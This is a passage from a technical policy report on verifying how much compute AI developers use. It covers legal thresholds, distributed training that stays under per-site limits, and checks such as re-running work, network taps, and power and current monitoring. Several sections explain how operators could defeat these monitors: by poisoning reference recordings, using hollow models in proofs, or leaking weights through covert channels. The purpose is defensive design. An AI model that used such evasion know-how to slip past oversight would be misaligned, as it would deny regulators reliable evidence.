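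Researchers were considering operators as a source of such records while the United States had a federal reporting rule. Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or above 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Governing Through the Cloud* used the order as a case study and proposed four roles for compute providers, its term for operators: securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules.

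Heim and colleagues called balancing confidentiality with reducing risk a critical challenge, and argued that such a scheme would have to become international to work well. For example, in the invented case, if operator B were in a country without reporting duties, the regulator's total would be 6.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

### Who has to count under current law

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set their thresholds by cumulative training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The model's provider must count the compute and, above the threshold, evaluate the model's safety and have testers attack it to find weaknesses. SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material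 changes. The developer must count this compute and meet transparency and incident-reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations.

In both cases the duty falls on the developer, and the operators do not have to add up the compute they supplied to it. A regulator therefore gets its first figure from the developer, which knows all its contracts but has a motive to understate the total.

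The lower European threshold is easier to check in the invented case. Operator A supplied more than six times 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so its records alone would justify asking the developer whether a model had crossed the threshold. For the Californian threshold, the regulator needs records from both A and B.

Because the count is cumulative, a model can cross a threshold after its main training run. If B's utilisation was 25%, the developer had used 9.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and had less than 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> left before the threshold. Fine-tuning on C's 2,000 accelerators would use that up in about a week. A verifier that stopped counting after 90 days would miss the crossing.

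### The US rule on remote access

In November 2026 the United States began to require some suppliers and operators to do part of this matching themselves, under an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which announced the rule, says it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

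Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced accelerators, but they could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips.

Under the new rule, a firm needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced accelerators and servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the accelerators' total processing performance. Restricted companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

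An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 of them stay just within the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the earlier rule would have exempted up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year. That is about 1,700 H100s.

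**Linked data centres.** The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network. If an operator gives a Chinese company access to 400 H100s at each of two sites, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, their combined 12.7 million exceeds it. Dividing capacity between connected buildings therefore doesn't avoid the rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also notes.

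Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator must combine the access of separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, the operator is over the limit if their access is combined, but at only about half of it if each company is counted separately.

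Pooled hardware also raises the question of how to measure a customer's access. If a customer uses 700 of operator C's type X accelerators at any one time, it has 11.2 million TPP, but C's scheduler could assign it any of the 5,000 in the pool, which total 80 million. The operator should decide in advance which measure to use, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise companies to document their method.

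**Indirect access.** The rule also covers some customers that are not restricted companies themselves. According to the firm's account of the preamble, the limit applies if such a customer trains AI models for a restricted company, helps train them, or only provides models to it. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence".) An operator may therefore need to know who its customers' customers are, but its existing contracts may not entitle it to ask.

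Suppliers have to get information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.

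If operator C were outside the United States, this presumption would lead C's supplier to ask C how it checks customers. C would then ask the reseller whom it serves, and the reseller would have to name the developer or risk losing the capacity. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that contracts prohibit restricted use and resale and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also advises operators to track the compute of each customer group across linked sites. An outside verifier could use the same records, although the rule requires them for a much narrower purpose.

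Under the rule, exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Firms that rely on this exclusion must report to the bureau every month, which adds a second source of data. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These details would help a verifier match companies to hardware. The reports need not include serial numbers, so they could not reveal a swapped unit.

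### Capacity and operations

The 12-million limit applies to the computing power a customer can use at once, whereas the EU and California count total operations. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a customer using 700 H100s for a year would do 8.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without exceeding the limit. A customer using 1,600 H100s for a week would exceed the limit on the first day but do only 3.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a twentieth as much.

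A capacity limit is easier to enforce because the operator doesn't need to measure utilisation or know how long the customer will stay. The operator can also apply it in advance, but can count FLOP only after the customer has used them. However, compliance is weak evidence of the size of the models a customer has trained. A customer exactly at the limit could do about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, close to the European threshold, and could go well past that threshold with 8-bit arithmetic.

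The bureau also uses a test based on shares, so an operator has to track both a customer's total compute and its share of the data centre's compute. The bureau reads an older rule as already requiring a licence to export advanced accelerators to a data centre where a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. A Chinese company that rented 510 of the 1,000 H100s in a data centre would be under the new limit, at 8.1 million TPP, but it would be the primary user. If it rented 1,000 out of 10,000, it would have only 10% of the compute but would exceed the new limit.

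One exception to the new limit depends on what the computing is used for. The limit doesn't apply to computing that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. An operator relying on the exception needs some way to tell what its customer runs. Katten notes that the preamble seems to say such operators will need a licence after 90 days anyway.

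### Doubts about the bureau's authority

In 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The bureau later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the new rule. Opponents could argue that the bureau would not have supported the bill if it already had that authority.

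The rule regulates the service indirectly, through the hardware. When an operator starts providing a restricted company with more computing than the limit allows, the bureau treats the change of use as an "in-country transfer" of the machines, even if they stay in the same rack with the same owner, and even if that owner had no part in the original export. The bureau's legal position is probably stronger for new shipments, because it ordinarily controls the export of goods, while calling a change of customer a transfer requires a much broader reading of the word.

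The bureau also says that the 50% test has applied since the older rule came into force, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* criticises the position as retroactive. Many companies had understood the rules to allow such rentals.

Operators that already provide restricted companies with a "significant volume of compute power" must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027. The rule doesn't define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12-million limit. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so some of these points may change. The customer records that the rule requires will be useful to a verifier only while the rule is in force.

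### Training runs spread over many sites

The rule on linked data centres relies on an operator knowing which sites work together. But a customer could rent machines from several operators and connect them with its own software. The rule's definition might cover this arrangement, but each operator would see only its own part.

Training one model in several places used to be impractical, but newer methods let accelerators exchange results less often and in smaller amounts. These methods can also combine different types of accelerator in one run, apparently without making the model worse. A verifier therefore can't assume that operator A's type X accelerators and operator B's type Y accelerators worked on different models.

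Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simulator to study whether developers could use these methods to avoid regulation. Rahman tested the strictest limit in the literature, the 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues from the same institute. The simulator estimates the cost of the hardware needed to reach each compute threshold while keeping every site below that limit.

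| Threshold | Compute (FLOP) | Estimated hardware cost | Compute needed for an equally good model in one place (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

(The first run in the table somewhat exceeds its threshold.) Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and produce models as capable as today's frontier models. The last column supports the claim about thresholds better than the claim about capability. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained in a single data centre with a fifth of that compute, which is roughly what the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4.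 Rahman considers this measure too pessimistic when the balance of model size and training data is moderately far from ideal, but in this run it is very far from ideal.

The estimates also extrapolate a long way. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 1/200 of California's threshold. The simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel, and Rahman applies them to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but considers the basic finding robust.

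The results also depend on how long a run can last. The simulator allows up to 740 days, assuming that a treaty has slowed progress in AI. At today's pace, by the same reasoning, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better hardware and methods. To do the same work in that time, a developer would need more than five times as much hardware. Rahman replies that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins. The model also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs.

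Tracking accelerators is a more promising way to detect such a run than capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic. According to Rahman, those two measures would probably fail because a determined developer could evade both. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place, and the run at California's threshold would use about 75,000 H100s at more than 4,700 sites. It would be difficult to keep that much hardware out of a register that covers most of the world's supply.

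Rahman would also change which groups of accelerators have to register. The draft treaty sets its limit by speed, but a site's memory largely determines how big a model it can train. One site can have several times as much memory as another of equal speed, so Rahman recommends adding a memory threshold to the compute threshold. Whistleblower programmes, surprise inspections and financial investigations would supplement the register. They become more effective the longer a training run lasts and the more people it involves, and a run across thousands of sites would need a great many people to keep it secret.

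## Testing for work that was not declared

Adding up the developer's compute at all three operators counts only work that somebody logged, billed or declared. To test whether the same accelerators also did other work, the verifier can subtract the accelerator-hours whose use it has confirmed from the total available, then work out whether the remainder would be enough for a prohibited run.

### Subtracting the confirmed work

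In the invented case, operator A had 43.2 million accelerator-hours available over 90 days. A secret run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation would need about 6.9 million hours, or 16% of the total. If the verifier has confirmed the use of 90% of the hours, 4.3 million remain. Those hours could supply about 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation and 9.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 60%, so a secret run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is very unlikely. To rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation, the verifier would have to confirm more than 98% of the hours.

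A weakness in this argument is that an accelerator may have spare capacity during a confirmed hour. At peak speed, A's accelerators could have done 15.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the declared work used 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, leaving 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> unused. Much of that capacity would be hard to use because the arithmetic units often wait for data, but a second job could probably use some of it. The verifier therefore has to confirm both that the declared work took place and that it left little capacity for other work.

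Attestation doesn't establish whether a device did undeclared work, because it doesn't measure how heavily the device was used. Counters inside the accelerator do measure activity, but the operator controls the machine that contains them. The checks in the table work even if readings from the operator's hardware are falsified.

| Check | Needed from the operator | Needed from the developer | Needed from the hardware supplier |
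|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples of declared work | Complete records, kept until the audit is over | Model, code and data for each sample, in a protected environment | Details of how the accelerator rounds numbers, or identical accelerators |
| Recording network traffic | Taps on every outside link, stored copies of the traffic, a guarded building | Consent to store its traffic, and keys to decrypt it | Nothing for the accelerators |
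| Limiting bandwidth | Groups of machines with slow links between them | Jobs that fit inside one group | Nothing for the accelerators |
| Measuring power or current | Meters on the supply lines, supervised reference recordings | A declaration of every kind of work | Peak speeds, and the voltage at each clock speed |

### Re-running samples of declared work

Re-running a job is the most direct way to confirm it. During the job, the operator records the inputs, outputs and settings of each piece of work and gives the verifier a hash of each record. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but the operator can't change the record without changing the hash. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching records. The verifier then repeats those pieces of work on separate hardware and compares the results. For a training run, the verifier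 can start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the declared steps and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

The sampling works as it does for missing accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which 0.1% of the records are false and 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. If every record represents the same amount of compute, 0.1% of the records would cover about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of operator A's declared work.

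Comparing the results is difficult because computers round after each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, and in a language model a tiny difference sometimes changes the next word. A verifier that accepts approximate matches gives the operator some freedom to hide things in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* examined two widely used programs for inference (running a finished model) and found that their results can be repeated exactly without slowing the operator down, provided the verifier has the right information and the software avoids certain operations whose order varies unpredictably.

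*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what the operator has to record: the accelerator model, the exact version of the AI model, how it was divided among accelerators, the software versions, and how many requests the machine processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, a program can reproduce the original rounding on a different kind of processor. Cankaya has done so for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, but has not yet optimised the program for speed.

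A matching result confirms what the work produced, but not how much compute it took. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could exaggerate how much compute its declared work needs and use the difference for something else. They think this is hardest to detect when the declared code itself contains unnecessary computations. The verifier therefore needs an independent measure of how busy the accelerators were, and power readings are one candidate.

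### Recording traffic between machines

Secret work is of little use to anyone outside a data centre until its results leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would make it hard to send results out unnoticed. The device would sit on every link between the data centre's machines and the outside world.

1. Optical splitters, which are pieces of fused glass fibre with no electronics in them, copy the light in the cable.
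2. The device hashes everything that passes and sends the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever the verifier receives. The operator can recompute the hashes and see that nothing else has leaked out.
4. The device also replaces parts of each message that a sender could otherwise use for hidden signals, such as its exact timing and some of the numbers in its address header. The replacements come from random numbers that the two sides generate together, so that neither can choose them.

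The verifier can later demand the traffic behind any hash and check whether the declared work explains it. Neither side has to trust a processor the other made. This matters between rival states because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden functions.

The design relies on guards and sensors to ensure that data can leave only through the tapped cables. It also detects only the export of results. An operator could still train a secret model and leave it on the machines, and the taps would not detect it until somebody tried to use it from outside. Taps on the links between accelerators would capture more of the computation, but those links are much faster, so recording their traffic costs more. The gateway is still a design, and its developers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

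### Limiting bandwidth

A verifier can also cap the speed of the links between groups of machines. Accelerators that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a server that answers questions mostly sends text. Scher and Thiergart explored setting the cap high enough for inference but too low for large training runs.

Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters of two bytes each, or one terabyte in total. Sending one copy over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. A training run that sent a copy at each of 100,000 steps would need 25 years for communication. Newer methods for training across many sites exchange results far less often. If the run sent a copy only every 500 steps, communication would take less than three weeks.

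Bandwidth limits are weaker now that training no longer needs constant communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds that they constrain reinforcement learning less than earlier stages of training, because much of reinforcement learning is inference. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* defines a property, compartmentalization, that inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have. It proposes protocols that a data centre could use to prove that its work has this property without revealing confidential information.

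AI companies already limit bandwidth to stop thieves from copying their models. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls a server and hides the model in the answers it sends to customers. They report that Anthropic has adopted upload limits against theft, but ordinary text is difficult to cap because inference servers produce around a terabyte of it a day. They propose regenerating some of the answers, since inference is repeatable enough that an answer the model would not have given stands out.

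### What a power meter can exclude

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the supply line limits how much work the accelerators can have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit is. They describe an accelerator's power as

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*<sub>0</sub>,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*<sub>0</sub> is overhead such as cooling and leakage. The meter shows only *P*. On an A100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, the most expensive combination of number format and data took about 25 times as much energy per operation as the cheapest. A small amount of expensive work can therefore look the same to a meter as a large amount of cheap work.

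β is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace cannot rule out. It is expressed as a share of what the machine could do in the same time at the peak speed of its declared number format. If β is 0.5, the operator could have hidden work equal to half that maximum. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the accelerator processes faster.

Hidden work has to fit within both the energy and the time that the declared work leaves free:

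energy limit = [*U* × (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) + Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *H*] ÷ *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

time limit = (1 − *U*) × *s*

*U* is the declared utilisation and *H* is the peak speed. Each declared operation uses between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub> of energy, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation can use. Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> is the uncertainty in the overhead, and *s* is the speed of hidden work relative to declared work. β is the smaller of the two limits. For the worst case, the verifier assumes the utilisation most favourable to the operator.

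On the A100, declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a range of 1.09. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, or 0.13 picojoules per operation at the peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Hidden 8-bit work needed at least 0.51 picojoules per operation and could run twice as fast. At a declared utilisation of 42%, energy limits hidden work to (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16 times the peak 16-bit speed, and time limits it to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times. This is the worst case, because declaring less work reduces the uncertainty in energy use that could conceal hidden work, and declaring more leaves less time to run it.

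A β of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, and perhaps no real job can have all three. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built schedules with hidden work that used about as much energy as a run without any. The most hidden work that passed the test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true figure for a test that uses both the meter and the declared number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

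The verifier can lower the upper bound with more information or stronger assumptions. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The verifier has a power meter and has confirmed that the declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| It has re-run the declared work, and knows the clock speed and memory use of the original run | 0.34 |
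| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two types of language-model computation that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The accelerator was in use throughout, so its overhead can't be as low as that of a cold one | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 isn't achievable today because it requires knowing the clock speed. A power meter doesn't show the clock speed, and no other method of observing it is ready for use. Without it, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna next to the rack might pick up the clock. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the accelerator, which an operator could try to violate.

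As an illustration, suppose these shares applied to operator A's peak capacity of 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With a β of 0.41, A could hide about 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, slightly more than everything it declared. With a β of 0.059, it could hide about 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just below the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The real values for A could be quite different, because the measurements come from individual A100s, type X is a different accelerator, and the 0.41 applies to a machine with a declared utilisation of about 22%. Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from the GPU's own sensor. An outside meter would also measure the energy used for power conversion and cooling, which would make β larger.

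### Recognising activity from the supply current

The way a GPU's current varies over time can reveal things that its total energy use doesn't. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling, while the prohibited work was training, run both undisguised and with five kinds of disguise.

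Software learned what the declared work looked like, without any examples of training, and flagged any five-second window that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including the disguised kinds. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

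Earlier researchers used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy this way and Rahman and Tajdari 98%, but that detection fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises missing from the examples. Software that learns only the declared work avoids this problem, because hidden work must then resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training.

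The method depends on the reference recordings, and errors in them can make the monitor raise false alarms or miss undeclared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time in the test, so anybody would have noticed the mistake. In another version, the software had learned only text generation, but Kimpson set its alarm threshold with recordings that included idle time. This made the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work either. An operator could deliberately cause the same silent failure by including training in the reference recordings. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training.

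The absence of an alarm therefore does not prove compliance. The verifier has to watch the operator make the reference recordings and should spread them over several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the text generation on other days. The verifier should also occasionally run known training to check that the monitor flags it. This test has to resemble what a cheating operator would do, since the monitor that missed the hidden training still flagged ordinary training almost every time.

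False alarms could be a serious problem at scale. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per accelerator, operator A's 20,000 accelerators would produce about 2,300 an hour. The true rate for a busy server is unknown, because most of those 8.8 hours were idle and less than half an hour was text generation. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, on a single GPU, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

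Power readings can't exclude large amounts of hidden work, while current readings detect nearly all of it, because the two studies use them for different purposes. Kimpson and colleagues put an upper bound on the amount of hidden work, using only the total energy and letting the operator choose the schedule that hides the most. Kimpson classifies activity, using features of the current's pattern that don't depend on its strength. (The probe doesn't measure voltage, so its readings couldn't have given the power.) An alarm shows that the GPU did something undeclared, but not how many operations it performed or whether it was training. The good detection rate was measured against five disguises, so it doesn't put a bound on what a cleverer one could hide.

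Inspectors could use the pattern to decide when to investigate, and the energy measurement to estimate the most an operator could have gained from any work the pattern didn't reveal. Neither study applied both tests to the same hidden job.

### Designs that need little trust

A verifier who re-runs work needs data that the developer wants to keep secret. Cankaya's design for MIRI is meant to solve this problem, as is *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

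In the ICML proposal, all traffic from the operator's machines passes through a verifier's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message. A word that the computation gives a 99% probability can carry only about 0.01 bits of unexplained information, while a word with a probability of one in a thousand can carry about 10 bits.

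Suppose a server sends out a terabyte of data a day, and its operator wants to smuggle out a secret model of the same size. If the operator could use the whole output for hidden data, this would take one day. If permitted computations explained 99% of the output, it would take 100 days. Smaller results are harder to stop, because a secret project's conclusions might fit into a few pages of text.

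The proposal offers three ways to do the recomputation without exposing secrets:

- The operator recomputes inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.
- The verifier recomputes inside an enclosure that the operator controls.
- The operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation gave a certain result, which doesn't reveal the secret data that went into it.

The proposal sketches a plan for a prototype and doesn't report on a finished one.

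Cankaya places the recomputation in a sealed-off room in the operator's own data centre, so confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted. The room contains at least three small computer clusters from different supply chains, and the operator, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them. All three clusters receive the same challenge and data, re-run the work and compare their verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive the result, which is normally only the hashes the verifier asked about. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. A compromised device could still leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault that makes the verdicts differ, so the two sides have to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

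Re-running a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer send the inputs to the accelerator but withhold the claimed output, so that a compromised accelerator can't copy it to fake a match.

The design includes an optional memory test. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces within a short deadline. If the machine returns them in time, it had no room for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Amodo Design, an engineering firm that works on AI verification, has begun experimenting with this test.

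Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's second choice for now because they are slow. zkLLM, one such system, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 random checks would keep one A100 busy for four weeks, which is affordable, but frontier models are much larger. Nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce an accelerator's rounding inside such a proof. Kimpson and colleagues also cite an attack on these proofs that uses a "hollow" model, which takes very little computation to run. A valid proof may therefore be weak evidence of how busy the hardware was.

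Many parts of the design already exist. Deutsche Börse monitors its exchange network in Frankfurt with 60 devices that copy and timestamp traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a gateway that removes hidden signals from network messages. Arms-control engineers have built systems that analyse radiation from a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed. The complete design is still a working draft. Engineers have yet to show that the tap's cross-checks withstand attack, that ordinary data centres can block hidden radio and power-line signals cheaply, and that the sealed room can get electricity without leaking information through the supply.

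Cankaya considers it more realistic to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to aim for perfect isolation. At one kilobit per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a gigabyte of text would take only three months. Cankaya also wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

A mismatch may result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but the checks will deter nobody if the verifier accepts every excuse. Cankaya proposes extensive testing to find out which false alarms are typical, and an agreed procedure for investigating other mismatches.

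### Mixed accelerators and several sites

The developer in the invented case uses two types of accelerator, X and Y, and every check that involves re-running work or measuring electricity has to treat them separately. Energy per operation differs between the types, so the verifier would need new measurements for each. Re-running type Y's work on type X would add uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34 if the verifier's accelerators came from a different vendor, but they assumed the size of the difference and didn't measure it. Monitoring electrical current would probably require a separate reference for each type, covering each kind of declared work.

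Network taps depend much less on the type of accelerator, because they record whatever passes through the cable. To re-run the work afterwards, the verifier still needs to know the details of how each type does arithmetic, which a supplier may regard as trade secrets. Cankaya's emulation method would at least mean that the verifier doesn't have to keep working units of every accelerator on the market.

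Testing is harder when there are several sites. For inference, Cankaya would draw the boundary around groups of a few hundred accelerators, so that mostly text and files cross it. For training, the boundary has to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps must handle far more data. If the developer trains one model at operators A and B together, the exchanged results leave one monitored site and enter another. A verifier that watches only A can't tell whether the data went to B or to a secret data centre. A comment on the design suggests monitoring all the authorised sites and requiring the hash of anything that leaves one to match the hash of something that arrives at another. Both sites would have to divide the traffic into the same blocks, and Cankaya leaves open how large those blocks should be.

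At operator C, the taps would have to cover the whole pool of 5,000 accelerators, and C would have to store the traffic of customers who have nothing to do with the audit.

Nobody has yet worked out a bound for power readings across a whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues leave this as an open question because the operator can choose how to divide declared work among the machines. They cite another study in which software detected training hidden in declared inference, but that study used simulated power readings for the data centre.

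Even a strict bound at each site may not be enough. If β were 0.059 at all three operators, the hidden work could be as much as 0.92 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at A, 0.73 × 10<sup>25</sup> at B and 0.09 × 10<sup>25</sup> at C. Each amount is below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but together they add up to 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The verifier therefore has to add the undetectable amounts across operators, just as it adds the declared ones.

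## Choosing the verifier, its access and its budget

The verifier must collect the evidence from operators A, B and C and add it up. It needs engineers who understand the hardware, legal power to demand records, and independence from the firms it audits, and none of the likely candidates has all three.

| Verifier | Independence | Technical access | Legal reach | Cost | Main conflict of interest |
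|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | Independent of the firms, but not of its own government | Can demand records and visits, but may lack specialists | Strong at home, weak abroad | Public staff and travel | May favour its own country's firms |
| Hardware supplier | Low | Excellent for its own products, poor for others | Contracts and warranties | Low per unit once the software exists | Sells to the firms it checks |
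| Operator's compliance staff | Lowest | Full access, but only at one operator | None outside the firm | Low | The audited firm pays them |
| Accredited private auditor | Moderate | Whatever the licence or contract grants | Depends on the government that accredits it | About $2.5 million a year per million accelerators | Clients may prefer a lenient auditor |
| Joint international team | High as a group, low for each member | Whatever the treaty allows | All member states | Probably the highest | Members may use visits to gather intelligence |

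The cost of the private auditor is a published estimate for inspections alone. The other entries are rough judgements.

### Suppliers and operators that check themselves

An operator's compliance staff know the data centre better than any visitor and can prepare inventories and logs cheaply, but they work for the firm under audit. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns of a similar problem with end-use certificates, in which buyers state how they will use controlled goods. A buyer that plans to divert the goods won't admit it, so someone else must corroborate the statement. Under the scheme in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a company's own team may check documents and customers, but only the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor inspects the site.

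The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) already calls for cloud companies to have an independent assessment by outside auditors at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company's audit charter guarantees independence, and reviews a sample of the company's proposed corrections to see whether it followed up on them. But the six auditing controls don't require anyone to count accelerators or measure compute, so a regulator would have to add both requirements.

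A supplier has a different conflict of interest, and Nvidia is the clearest example. It sells the accelerators, certifies their keys, publishes the reference values for their firmware and, through Fleet Intelligence, runs the servers that estimate their location. If Nvidia reported that a large customer had moved 5,000 accelerators, it could lose that customer and face questions about the original sale. Probably nobody else would have the data to notice the move if Nvidia overlooked it. The inspectors in the Super Micro case also worked for the seller, according to prosecutors.

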